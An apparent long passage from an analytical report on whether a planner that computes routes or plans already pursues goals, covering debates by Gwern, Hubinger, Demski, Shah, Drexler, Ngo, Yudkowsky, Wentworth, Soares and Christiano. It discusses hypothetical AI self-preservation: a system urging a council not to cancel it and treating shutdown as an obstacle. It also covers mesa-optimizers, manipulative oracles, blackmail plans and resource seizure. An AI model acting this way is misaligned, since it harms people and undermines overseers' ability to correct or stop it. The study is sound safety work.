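The proof compares the best agent with the best tool, so it assumes they differ and can't show that a tool is already an agent. Some of Gwern's evidence also involves less action in the real world than it seems to. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, and became superhuman only after playing against itself. That shows the value of trying things out, but AlphaGo did so on a simulated board. A commenter who worked in high-frequency trading made a similar point about the essay's other examples, writing that picking training examples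 or tuning a network's settings is very far from full autonomy and doesn't seem dangerous.

### What a computation is worth

If computations are actions, a program needs some way to choose among them. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a general rule in their research on "metareasoning", or reasoning about how to reason. In simplified form,

value of a computation = (expected value of the decision after the computation) − (value of the decision now) − (cost of the computation).

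Suppose a route planner has calculated that the drive through A takes 60 minutes. It estimates that the drive through B takes either 50 or 80 minutes with equal probability, or 65 on average, so if it had to answer now, it would recommend A. A more detailed calculation would determine which figure is right for B. The program would switch to B if the answer was 50 and stay with A if it was 80, so the expected drive after the calculation is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 60 = 55 minutes, 5 minutes less than A. If the driver has to wait 2 minutes for the result, the calculation saves 3 minutes on average, and the program should do it. If she has to wait 6 minutes, it adds 1 minute on average, and the program should recommend A immediately.

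Another calculation might show that the drive through A takes 58 or 62 minutes instead of 60. Even if accurate, it would leave the driver worse off, because A would beat B's average of 65 minutes either way and the driver would have waited for a result that didn't change the route.

A program that follows this rule takes the world into account, as its programmer has described it, because it calculates in minutes of a real person's time. But its only options are to calculate further or to print now, so it never compares a future in which the driver reaches G with one in which she stays at home. The rule adds the goal of giving a good answer quickly, and the program achieves that by printing, even if nobody drives anywhere.

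Gwern notes that a network trained only to minimize error would spend as long as it could on every problem, so designers penalize it for each extra step. The right penalty depends on factors outside the program, such as the price of computing hardware and how useful the results are to people. The program takes this number as given, just as it does the address that the driver types in.

The answer would change if the program had more options, as with the self-managing search that Bostrom described. If it could also send a drone to look at the road through B, it might do so under the same rule, and it would then be acting in the world to get a better answer.

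Gwern doubts that anyone can keep the two lists apart. On his view there is no firm boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only many layers between the core of the program and the far end of the world, and a program that can model and control more of these layers can do more. A discussion below a different essay produced a good example. One commenter was confident that the tree search in a chess program would never hit on killing other programs to free up resources. Another described how it could happen:

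1. A neural network guides the search, and in some games it explores so many moves early on that the computer runs out of memory.
2. The operating system responds by shutting down a program, which may not be the chess program.
3. The chess program can now use the freed memory to examine more positions, so its evaluations improve.
4. Training reinforces the habit of exploring widely at the start.

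Nothing in the chess program represents the other programs. The scenario shows that a search can affect things outside itself through the resources it consumes, and that training can strengthen those effects. They are not influence in the sense defined earlier, because the program doesn't choose its outputs by predicting their effects on the computer. A* couldn't learn this behavior, since it follows the same rule on every run. The commenter granted that the design details would matter, and someone else pointed out that a simple cap on memory would prevent the problem.

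Gwern's most provocative suggestion is that Google Maps itself is a "secret agent" with a hidden objective, despite what its designers intended. Its recommendations change the traffic, sometimes for the worse, because drivers who each take their own quickest route can slow one another down. Google presumably also runs constant experiments on its users and keeps whatever makes them use the service more. If so, the description seems fair for the whole service, which would be choosing each display by the score it would get if shown. But even then, the service pursues a different goal from the one it computes a plan for. It pursues visits to the website and advertising revenue, while the search inside it looks for a fast route to G.

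### Searching a map and steering a car

Some of the confusion came from the word "optimizer", which people applied to route planners, thermostats and imagined superintelligences. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) defined it more narrowly in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. They count planning algorithms as optimizers, so A* is an optimizer under their definition.

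Hubinger and colleagues also use "goal" for whatever a system optimizes for, and "pursue a goal" for optimizing. By these definitions, the unplugged route planner pursues a goal and the identity claim is true. But pursuing a goal in this sense is only selection. Hubinger and colleagues are worried about systems that move coherently toward an unsafe objective, and they acknowledge in a footnote that they assume search makes a system coherent in this way. They consider the assumption reasonable but are unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for such coherence.

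Hubinger and colleagues mainly discussed optimizers that nobody wrote. Training searches through possible settings of a neural network, and it may find a network that also searches. One of their examples is a program that has to output a path through a maze. If the maze is long, a list of every turn takes more space than a general method for solving mazes, so a training process that favours short programs might find the general method even if it only ever sees one maze. They call the result a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", since it sits one level below the training process). The maze program is a reporting planner, because it outputs a path that nobody has to walk.

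They give a simple formula for when this is likely. Let P be the total amount of optimization that training can supply, N the number of different situations the program must handle, x the amount of optimization that the program does for itself in each situation, and f(x) what training has to spend to find a program that can do this. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose that training has 100 units of optimisation power to divide equally among the situations a program will face. Finding a program that searches takes 80 of those units, but the program then supplies 5 units of its own in each situation. With two situations, a program that doesn't search gets 100 / 2 = 50 units in each, and one that searches gets 20 / 2 + 5 = 15. With fifty situations, the first gets 2 and the second gets 5.4. In this model, training on varied problems therefore favours programs that search.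 Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with many questionable simplifications, but it suggests that planners could arise inside systems whose builders didn't intend to make one.

This weakens an earlier argument against the identity claim, that a planner's goal is just an input, like an address. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors, it might head for some other red object. If the program only prints paths, it would print a path to that object, and the user couldn't correct it by typing "door" again. The program has a goal of its own in a thin sense, since nobody chose the objective or can easily replace it, but it uses the objective only to pick paths.

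The best objection to the definition is that it is a poor test of whether a system is pursuing a goal. It includes a planner whose advice everybody ignores and excludes a plant that grows around obstacles toward the light. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that no general and precise definition of an optimizer exists, and Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define".

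Demski raised this objection within weeks. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), he proposed dividing optimizers into selection and control processes. A selection process can try any option, learn how good it is and move on to another, and only its final output matters. A control process gets one course of events and has to steer it. His example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly two paths and keep the better one. Each choice it makes also changes what it can do next.

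The route planner shows how much this matters. On the map with four towns, A* examined A first, then found the better route through B and returned a plan of length 7. Examining A added nothing to the driver's trip, because the program could discard that route before anyone drove it. A car with no map has to explore by driving. It goes from S to A, a distance of 2, learns that G is another 6 away, and returns to S to try the other road. By the time it reaches G through B, it has driven 2 + 2 + 5 + 2 = 11.

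For Demski, the distinction is close to that between a map and the territory. We measure a selection process by how good its choice is according to its own model, and a controller by what actually happens. The unplugged planner selects routes to G very well but has no control over whether anyone gets there. A thermostat explores no alternatives, yet it keeps a room at 20 degrees while people open and close the windows. Demski thought that systems start to look like agents before they begin to search, so neither planning nor pursuit, in the sense of persistence, requires the other.

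Search and control often occur together. The best way people know to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it, as in a chess program that examines many moves before making each one. Demski also noticed that a search can have a controller inside it, which clarifies Gwern's argument. A clever search has to decide which option to evaluate next, and each evaluation uses processing time that the program can't get back. These decisions are therefore a control problem, with the aim of finding a good answer quickly. A* selects among routes, but it controls its own search, which is a real process with a real result and ends when the route appears on the screen.

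The best objection to the distinction comes from *Selection vs Control* itself. Near the end, Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system. Seen from outside, any search has one chance to produce a good output, so a planner's printout is as irreversible as a turn of the steering wheel. There are also mixed cases, such as a service that tests routes on real drivers to learn which are fast. It can try every option, as a search does, but each bad recommendation makes somebody late. What a planner controls therefore depends on what its trials consist of, and as long as they are entries in memory, it controls only its own computation.

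### Goals that fit any behaviour

Other people tried to infer goals from how consistently a system chooses. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each improvement. She swaps an apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, and ends up where she started with three cents less. A very capable AI presumably wouldn't lose money like this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as though she were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Some readers concluded from the example and the theorem that a sufficiently intelligent machine must have goals.

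In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this doesn't follow. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, an answer to him, reconstructs his argument from two premises: any behaviour whatsoever maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. To see that the first is true, let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action, and define

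U(h, a) = 1 if the system would do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

Every system gets a perfect score on the U made for it. The route planner scores 1 for printing S–B–G after a request for G. A robot that twitches at random scores 1 for each twitch, and if it breaks down, we can say that it was maximizing a function that gave 1 to breaking down at that moment. Because we can construct such a function for any behavior, we can't use it to learn what, if anything, the robot is trying to do. Karnofsky had made much the same point about Google Maps in passing, and Shah made it a general argument.

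So finding a utility function that fits the unplugged planner's behaviour isn't enough to show that it has a goal. But Shah's argument doesn't show that the planner lacks a goal either, because the planner's objective is written in its code and doesn't have to be fitted afterwards. Shah expected that a system that maximizes the expectation of an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed. The only reason this doesn't apply here is that the planner maximizes the score of a route on its map.

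Many readers accepted Shah's logic but still thought he had missed something. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, concluded in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that Shah was broadly right but that the issue was more complex than he made out. The best objection is that the formula lets the utility function U depend on the whole history and on the action itself. If U may depend only on the state of the world, such as where the car is, we can't invent a utility function for every pattern of behaviour. Shah answered that we would then need a reason to expect an AI to care about states of the world, and that the theorem doesn't provide one.

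*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argued against Shah that these arguments do create a pressure toward goals. A much later critic argued that if engineers grade an AI by its results, strategies that go round in circles will get poor grades and disappear. This is persuasive for systems trained on results, but the pressure depends on which results are graded. A planner graded on how well its routes do on a stored map would be pushed only to find better routes on that map, while one graded on how many drivers arrive would be pushed to use the score if it were shown it.

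The comments on Shah's post also contain the most direct denial from these years that computing a plan for a goal is already pursuing it. One commenter argued that protecting the world from dangerous AI would take sophisticated long-term plans, and that the ability to generate such plans is goal-directed almost by definition. Someone, apparently Shah, replied that the ability to plan doesn't imply goal-directedness, because an AI could find plans that get people what they want when they carry them out, without seeking resources or protecting itself. The reply gave Google Maps as an example.

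The commenter answered that Google Maps was irrelevant because it works within a model that people gave it. A generally intelligent system builds its own model of the world, and any good model will show that resources are useful for almost any aim. This is true, but a system can learn that money would help someone get to G without trying to get money. The commenter also argued, more persuasively, that people who blindly follow a plan they can't understand become an extension of the AI, while people who can understand the plan might as well let the AI carry it out. In the first case, the planner and its obedient readers do together form something that executes plans, but the readers can still stop obeying.

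### Planning as a service, and as one ingredient of agency

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer at the Future of Humanity Institute, criticized the habit of imagining advanced AI as a mind with a utility function. He proposed that a collection of AI services could come to cover every human task, including the development of new AI. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a short encyclopedia entry on his proposal, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time, and contrasts it with an agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely.

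The unplugged route planner takes one address, runs for a fraction of a second on one computer, and returns one list of roads. Drexler thinks a more intelligent system could be just as limited. He treats the design of complicated engineering projects as a planning task that superintelligent systems could do safely, because it breaks down into subtasks that don't resemble an agent's work, and people oversee the result. He also notes that trivial agents can easily meet the rationality conditions in theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and that such an agent can apply reasoning of any power to a narrow job.

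Drexler accepted that a system which optimizes its advice for results will tend to manipulate its clients' decisions. It need not do so if it optimizes for the results *given* that the client takes a certain action, which is the score if carried out. He suggested that an advisory system could list several options with their projected costs, benefits and risks. He also warned that competition might favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing", which is Gwern's economic argument applied to messages.

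Drexler's bounds apply to the planning job but not to what people do with its results. A planning service might take one second to produce a plan that runs for fifty years. If another service carries out each step and a third reports back, the services together could keep working toward a goal even though each one stops on time. Drexler wrote that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study. His proposal is convincing for a single planner, which has no aim beyond its task, but less convincing for a network of services that nobody has designed as a whole.

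In his 2020 series *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo described agency in terms of six properties, including planning, rather than a single defining one. A system can have each property to a greater or lesser degree. The table applies all six to the unplugged planner and to the car that replans when it finds a road closed.

| Ngo's criterion | Unplugged planner | Car that replans |
|---|---|---|
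| Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and affects it | No | Barely, since it only tracks its own position |
| Planning: it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones | Yes | Yes |
| Consequentialism: it chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes | Yes, on its map | Yes, on its map |
| Scale: its choices are sensitive to effects over large distances and long periods | Only as far as G | Only as far as G |
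| Coherence: all its parts work toward carrying out the plan it judges best | No, since nothing in it carries out a plan | Yes |
| Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change | No | Yes, on the road |

By this standard, the unplugged planner clearly has two of the six properties, has a little of a third, and lacks the rest. The car has more, but it is still weak on scale and self-awareness, so few people would fear it. The list also explains why people on both sides found their own view obvious. Any planner looks like a small agent to someone thinking mainly of the properties in the second and third rows, but not to someone thinking of the last two.

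Ngo offered the list as a starting point, didn't claim that it was precise or complete, and didn't say how much each property matters. A more serious objection is that the properties may not be independent. A better planner for harder problems will probably have to consider effects that are more distant in space and time, which increases its scale. If its users will come back for more advice, it may also need to represent itself in its own model, as the adviser on air defences did, and that is at least a step toward self-awareness. Improving a planner could therefore strengthen several of the properties in the table without anyone intending to build an agent. Coherence is the exception, because it requires something that carries out the chosen plan. A better search over routes doesn't supply that, though the best plan it finds might begin with telling someone to build a system that does.

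## The argument moves from the planner to the plan, and then to persistence (2021 to 2023)

In September 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky about planners that don't carry out their plans. They argued for several hours in a chat channel while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute moderated. Ngo hoped people could build an AI that understands the world much better than they do but is much less of an agent, and then use it for research on making later systems safe.

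Yudkowsky doubted that the two abilities could be separated so easily. He said that a program that has learned to drive red cars will be very close to being able to drive blue ones, even if it has never driven one. He was talking about what engineers would get by default, and he allowed exceptions. He thought it plausible that a program could prove theorems at a superhuman level, in a form that a computer can check, without being an agent. But he wanted an AI that could do something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, and he knew of no theorem whose proof would do that.

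### Planning for situations that nobody is in

Ngo then described a system that makes much better plans than any human and only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked what criterion it would use to choose the plans, and why it should matter that its output passes through people before affecting the world. If a superintelligence designs a molecular machine, the result is the same whether it sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory itself or somebody retypes it into an email.

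He is right that a typist who can't understand the sequence adds no safety. But she is the one who carries it out, and if she goes home early, it isn't executed.

Yudkowsky then supposed that the planner does exactly what people ask. It would still output plans that lead to high-scoring outcomes when people follow them. He called this "consequentialist", meaning that it involves choosing by predicted results, not that it follows the ethical theory of that name. He said that a planner without this property would be "nonwet water". In his view, the work is consequentialist, whatever does it. He had often asked people to picture a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. Its outputs could kill everyone even though the machine has no thoughts.

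The time machine is a slightly misleading model of the planner Ngo had in mind. It scores a plan by how many paperclips would result from showing it to someone, so it would lie if that led to more paperclips. Ngo's planner could instead score a plan by how many paperclips would result from carrying it out.

Ngo considered a purer case, in which a planner takes a hypothetical situation and a goal and returns a plan. On the map with four towns, a user could add an imaginary bridge from S straight to G, and the program would recommend crossing it. The plan is consequentialist, since it would get a driver to G in the situation described, but the program is hardly trying to get anyone across a bridge that doesn't exist.

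Yudkowsky accepted that such a planner makes sense and said it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". Training might not produce a system that cared only about hypothetical situations, and a plan that would harm its readers in an imagined situation might also harm them in the real one. He then proposed a thought exercise in which the same planner, unchanged inside, is given the real world as its hypothetical situation. He said the planner would now be very dangerous, even though it had not acquired any new psychological property such as "caring".

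The exercise gives good reason to think that the danger doesn't depend on caring, but it is rather awkward for the identity claim. If nothing inside the planner changes, it was pursuing a goal in the world in both cases or in neither. There was nothing in the world for it to pursue when it was planning for the unbuilt bridge, so it was pursuing one in neither. A defender could answer that the same computation acquires a real target once the map is real, but then the target comes from the input, as it did when a user typed in an address.

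At this point Soares remarked that some readers would protest that the hypothetical planner, even when it works on real problems, only describes plans that would work if executed, whereas the frightening system executes them. Yudkowsky replied, "That is in fact a difference!" but added that the planner is only one line of code away from being the frightening system, so it is likely to be frightening in many of the same ways. Tallinn had made the same point about his master program ten years earlier, and in both cases the extra line would make the program an agent.

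### Ninety-nine percent and one percent

Ngo still hoped that a planner might put little of its effort into manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. He asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time solving the problem and 1% on manipulation, perhaps by letting it output only a short outline.

Yudkowsky answered that a system designing molecular machines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. He also thought the AI's own thinking wouldn't be divided between solving the problem and managing the humans. People draw that boundary, but for a paperclip-making time machine both are just outputs that lead to paperclips. On short outlines, he offered a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", which is perfectly safe and useless. He thought the danger came from how hard a system has to work to find the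 plan.

Ngo granted that the two kinds of work don't differ deeply, but thought that the first systems to surpass humans at research could still be better at one than the other, as people are. In his written summary, he said that an AI which finds the best plan for a given scenario does consequentialist reasoning "without itself being a consequentialist". To be one, it would also have to use its problem-solving skills to choose its own actions, including what it says, as a means to its goals. In this report's terms, Ngo's planner has selection without influence.

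### The danger in the plan itself

Soares thought that Ngo and Yudkowsky were partly misunderstanding each other, and in his notes on the debate he restated Yudkowsky's point as the claim that the consequentialism "is in the plan, not the cognition". Suppose that someone finds a plan for founding a company that brings its founder wealth and acclaim virtually every time anybody tries it. To work so reliably, the plan must cover rivals, setbacks and surprises, perhaps with superhumanly good methods for finding a competitor's weak points. Soares considered such a plan scary whether or not an agent-like mind with objectives produced it.

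He connected this with the old argument about consistent choice: the less a plan's steps undermine each other, the more the plan behaves as if one coherent preference governed it. Soares worried because the theorems behind that argument don't determine *which* preference. A plan that stays on course despite every obstacle may also stay on course despite people who want to stop it.

A plan like this contains persistence in the form of written instructions. A printed route could include "if the road from B is closed, go back and take the road through A", and a driver who followed enough instructions like that would reach G despite almost any obstacle. But neither the paper nor the program that printed it carries out the instructions.

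Shah later drafted a summary of the debate for his newsletter and sent it to both men. In the published exchange between Shah and Yudkowsky, the draft gives Yudkowsky's view as "It is the plan itself that is risky", even if no agent specifically wanted the goal that the plan serves. Yudkowsky rejected the second half. He found the notion of no agent wanting the goal confused, and said he would tell anyone stuck on the word "agent" to stop using it. He also denied that leaving the execution to people was a significant improvement if the plans were powerful enough to save the world. (In September he had been a little more generous about planners restricted to hypothetical situations.)

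Yudkowsky thought the question of whether planners want anything was a distraction, so he wasn't claiming that they want nothing. Shah thought it does help to keep a planner from executing its own plans. A plan that people carry out can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for them to notice where it leads, so a planner would have to be more intelligent before it became that dangerous.

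### A list of plans that work

In 2022 the LessWrong writer Raemon published *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a lightly fictionalized conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Raemon begins by guessing that the trouble comes from hidden optimizers inside an AI. Wentworth tells him that he is missing something, and argues roughly as follows:

1. Imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work.
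2. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources and steering by consequences, because both help with almost any difficult goal.
3. Steering by consequences is simple to specify, while human values are complicated. Most ways of acquiring resources will therefore violate something that people value.
4. An oracle that honestly reports a workable plan will probably report one that is hostile to people.

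To illustrate step 3, suppose a plan respected human values only if twenty independent yes-or-no details were right, and the search did not favour the right answers. Only one plan in 2²⁰, or about a million, would have all twenty right.

Wentworth stresses that he has said nothing about agents choosing plans or acting in the world and is "just listing the plans". This abandons the claim that computing a plan for a goal is already pursuing it. The list would be equally dangerous if a process without goals had written it. Karnofsky could accept all four steps and still maintain that his tool wants nothing, but he would lose some of the reassurance. Armstrong had pointed out in 2014 that a tool's best plan might be to build an agent, and Wentworth's argument extends this worry to nearly every plan strong enough to matter.

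How far the argument extends depends on which plans are on the list. No route on the map with four towns acquires resources, because the only available actions are drives between towns. A planner also ranks plans by its objective rather than picking a workable one at random. Designers can add penalties or forbid actions, although they would have to think of every one that is needed. Wentworth's conclusion is fairly convincing for a planner that can propose any plan and looks only for the one most likely to succeed. It becomes less convincing as either condition is relaxed.

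Raemon doubts that people reading the plans could always tell which ones were bad, and notes that they might have to read a huge number before finding a good one. A commenter thought the number of plans was manageable. Each bit of selection halves the possibilities, so finding a good plan takes about 7 bits if one in a hundred is good and about 33 if one in ten billion is. The second search is bigger but not obviously different in kind. Someone else objected that judging a single plan might take ten hours, so judging even a hundred million would take over 100,000 years.

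The first commenter's answer was to train a neural network to imitate the judges. People had already taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly choosing which of two attempts looked more like one, so they didn't have to wait for a perfect backflip to appear by chance. This answer is promising for plans that people can compare at a glance. But if the judges were mistaken about what a plan to cure cancer would do, the network would learn the same mistakes.

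### From chess to the galaxy

Ngo replied to the dialogue by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks and asking whether the argument still held.

| Task | Ngo's view of the argument |
|---|---|
| Win a chess game against a grandmaster | Clearly fails |
| Write a Shakespeare-level poem | Very likely fails |
| Solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics | Probably fails |
| Found a billion-dollar company; cure cancer; found a ten-trillion-dollar company; take over the USA; solve the alignment problem | Open |
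| Take over the galaxy | Holds, he was willing to suppose |

The argument is worded the same way in every row, so something other than the wording must determine where it starts to hold. Ngo accepted that people need to be agents to cure cancer. But people are badly designed for much abstract thinking, which is why computers easily beat them at chess. A system that is less of an agent than a person might likewise be better at curing cancer.

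One commenter proposed that a task's safety depends on how easy it is and how isolated it is from the rest of the world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is very hard but isolated, whereas founding a company is hard and closely tied to the rest of the world. Ngo thought this made sense but didn't explain why the line should fall at one level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Nobody claimed to know the exact threshold. Another commenter suggested that a specialized program could make a billion dollars by trading shares, but that building a product in a competitive industry requires outwitting rivals, and a program that can do that is not far from realizing it could outwit people in general.

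Others denied that chess was safe even in the first row. Suppose an oracle with wide knowledge of the world searches for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. Its user might blunder or fall ill during a long game, so the oracle recommends asking the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realizes the user knows about his affair and loses on purpose. Real chess programs never suggest this, because their programmers gave them only chess moves to choose from and could state the goal exactly within the game.

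That is the most useful answer Ngo got. It explains why minimax is harmless at any depth, and it replaces the vague question of how hard a task is with two questions that engineers can ask without considering whether the planner has goals. They can ask whether they can state what they want in every situation the planner can consider and, if not, whether they can check what its plans would do.

Another answer was that a powerful general AI would seize resources even to win at chess. Ngo replied that a highly agentic system will do undesirable things when given almost any task, so we can infer little from this about the *first* system able to do a particular task. He argued that humans took over the world without having solved the Riemann hypothesis because evolution had shaped them more for power than for mathematics. He hoped engineers could build systems with the opposite bias.

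### When a plan is too long to write down

Soares added that a full research plan would be too long for a scientist to write down in advance, since each experiment may have several results and each result calls for a different next experiment. With three possible results each, ten experiments give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences of results to prepare for. A surprising result may also force her to rethink the whole subject. Soares wrote that a "reasoner" compresses the plan, because it has to process only the results that actually occur.

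He concluded that four things can happen when an oracle is asked for something very difficult. It may find no plan, or run out of memory and time, and in either case it is useless. It may return a plan that includes running a reasoner, and people then have to make that reasoner safe. Or it may ask for fresh observations and return only the next action. In that case the oracle itself needs to be safe, because people will follow it step by step through events they can't foresee.

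Commenters tested the first part of this on chess, asking whether anyone could write a book of moves that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of the time. One commenter searched records of past games for an opening in which Black's replies are nearly forced. The likeliest replies to the first six moves had frequencies of 73%, 72%, 83%, 100%, 55% and 85%, which multiply to about 20%. The written line would therefore have failed in four games out of five by that point, with most of the game still to play. Soares conceded that some plans can be shortened without a full reasoner, and that a cure for cancer might come from very fast trial and error.

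His comment gives a good reason to expect long tasks to involve replanning, but it leaves open what does the replanning. In the third case, the planner prints its plan and stops, and the reasoner described in the plan persists once somebody builds it. In the fourth, the planner produces one step at a time, and something else has to keep requesting the next one.

### Wanting, as seen from outside

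In his 2022 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defined agentic planning as making *and executing* plans, so a system that only reports plans doesn't count. In November 2023, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares proposed instead to ignore what happens inside a system and look only at what it does. If it brings about some outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, then it "wants" that outcome in what he called the behaviourist sense.

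He illustrated this with an example he attributed to Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals.

Soares was answering people who said that language models had turned out not to want much, and that those who had predicted agents should admit it. He replied that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that these were more or less the same fact. Long plans keep running into unexpected obstacles, he argued, and a system that switches to a new target after each one won't finish, so a system that does finish must keep returning to its original target. He claimed that imagining success at such tasks without wanting meant imagining "a contradiction—or at least an extreme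 surprise".

He also claimed, with less argument, that the target a system keeps returning to may not be the one its trainers chose. For example, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans invented birth control. If a very capable system has learned to remove every obstacle on the way to the wrong target, then people who try to switch it off are "just another wrench", meaning one more obstacle to remove.

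Soares's definition of wanting requires persistence and whatever execution it takes to get past an obstacle. By that standard, the car that turns back at the closed road wants to reach G, and the unplugged planner doesn't. So even if his argument succeeds, it applies to systems that finish long tasks, not to a program that only computes a plan for one. He also treated wanting as a matter of degree and said that chess programs already had some of it.

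Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought Soares had overstated the connection between planning well and wanting something. He argued that a system may be very good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. He suggested asking the same system about Y. If it answers equally well, it may just be good at predicting what actions lead to. Christiano said language models already proposed ways around obstacles when asked, but a user could change what they aimed at by changing the request. The usual arguments about dangerous AI, he said, depend on a system whose aims people can't control or test. He accused Soares of treating the first kind of "wanting" as if it were the second.

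Christiano expected more capable systems to be more likely to want things. He thought training would cause this, because a system that earns high reward in many different situations may come to want reward or something correlated with it. Long tasks had no special role in his explanation.

Another commenter described how a system could complete a long task without wanting its result. Engineers could train a model on one-hour stretches of a six-month project, with a person rating each hour's actions by how much they seem to help. The model might learn to propose steps the rater will like without ever acquiring a six-month aim. The commenter compared this to a company, which can pursue a distant goal through employees who don't care about it. Someone objected that the employees still want to please their bosses. That seems true, but pleasing a boss is a different goal from the company's.

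### One long task, described twice

A small town wants to reopen the damaged bridge on the road from B to G by autumn. An ordinary program keeps the goal and a log of events in a file. Every morning it sends the file to a language model with a prompt for the next step, and emails any letter the model drafts. In March the model suggests asking three firms for prices. In May the cheapest firm goes bankrupt, and the model suggests the second cheapest. In July the steel is two months late, so the model proposes borrowing a temporary bridge from the army. The road opens in September.

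Christiano's description fits the model. When it answers in July, its only record of March is what the file contains. If someone had asked it on the same morning how to keep the bridge closed, it might have drafted an equally good letter. When nobody sends it the file, it does nothing.

Soares's description fits the model and the program together. A bankruptcy and a steel shortage each pushed the project off course, and each time the whole system found another way to the same result. A commenter who tried to state Soares's side fairly said that the model and the surrounding program together may have plenty of wants, even if the model alone has none. He added that people will face pressure to let such systems remove more obstacles on their own, since the systems get more done that way.

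The two descriptions are compatible because they describe different systems. In the larger system, the file supplies the target, the program supplies the persistence, and the model supplies the means. A town clerk could replace the program by asking the model for advice each morning and sending the letters herself, and the bridge would still open. Soares had made the same point in his notes on Ngo and Yudkowsky, where he said that an AI and a human replanning together in a loop can keep to a target, as an AI alone can.

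Suppose the log includes a note that the council will cancel the program on Friday. When prompted for the next step toward opening the bridge, the model might suggest persuading the council to wait. The model could answer this way without having a goal of keeping the program running, but the larger system would be resisting its own shutdown. One of Soares's critics thought that people had good protection against this with the systems of 2023, because people wrote the program themselves and could read the intermediate goals in plain text. The critic warned that this protection could disappear if most of a system's ability came from training it on results.

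A defender of Soares argued about the model by itself. When someone said he could make plans to destroy the world without wanting to destroy it, the defender replied that this changed the subject, since the person making the plans would still want *something*, such as to answer the question. Another commenter responded that a system able to explain how to solve a problem won't necessarily solve that problem when it obstructs the explanation. This is probably the discussion's clearest statement of the difference between answering and wanting. For example, a model that runs out of memory while drafting a letter about steel may simply stop, whereas the blender would have looked for more memory.

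Long tasks may not require a fixed target. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* had observed that a person looking for a new job may find that her preferences change well before she gets one. She perseveres through rejections while remaining open to persuasion about what the job should be. Soares's argument requires the target to stay the same long enough to get past each obstacle, which is a weaker requirement than that nobody can change it.

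A reviewer in LessWrong's retrospective review of posts from 2023, which ended in February 2025, agreed with Soares's main point and called it important but not new. Investors who complain that an AI can't run a company by itself, and safety researchers who are relieved that it doesn't pursue distant goals by itself, have noticed the same thing. But the reviewer voted against honouring the post, because it ignored the known reasons for hope. A system could want to finish a long task and also want to act with integrity, and the desire for integrity could win when the two conflict. Its desires might work in a way that never made betrayal attractive. Or people could decline to build systems that finish long tasks on their own, and keep a human in the loop, as the town would if it left the letters to its clerk.

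## Formal tests for goals, and plans found inside trained networks (2018 to 2026)

Soares judged a system by whether it gets past obstacles, and Christiano by whether a user can redirect it. Two people applying either criterion could reach different answers, and for the bridge project the answer also depended on what counted as the system. Since 2018, research groups that include members of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have proposed tests with exact definitions. We can apply each test to the route planner twice, once when it prints S–B–G on a screen and once when it drives the car.

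### Does a goal explain the behaviour better than a rule?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that we can explain a thing either mechanically or by what it seems to want, and that one explanation often works better than the other. Newton's laws are more useful for explaining a falling stone, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't tell us why it follows a parabola. For a Go-playing network, the goal is the more useful explanation, because we can say in one line that the network wants to win, while a mechanical description of it is a huge list of numbers.

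Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. A "device" description of a system is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An "agent" description is a goal, with some allowance for mistakes. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the agent descriptions, and D is the same average over the device descriptions.

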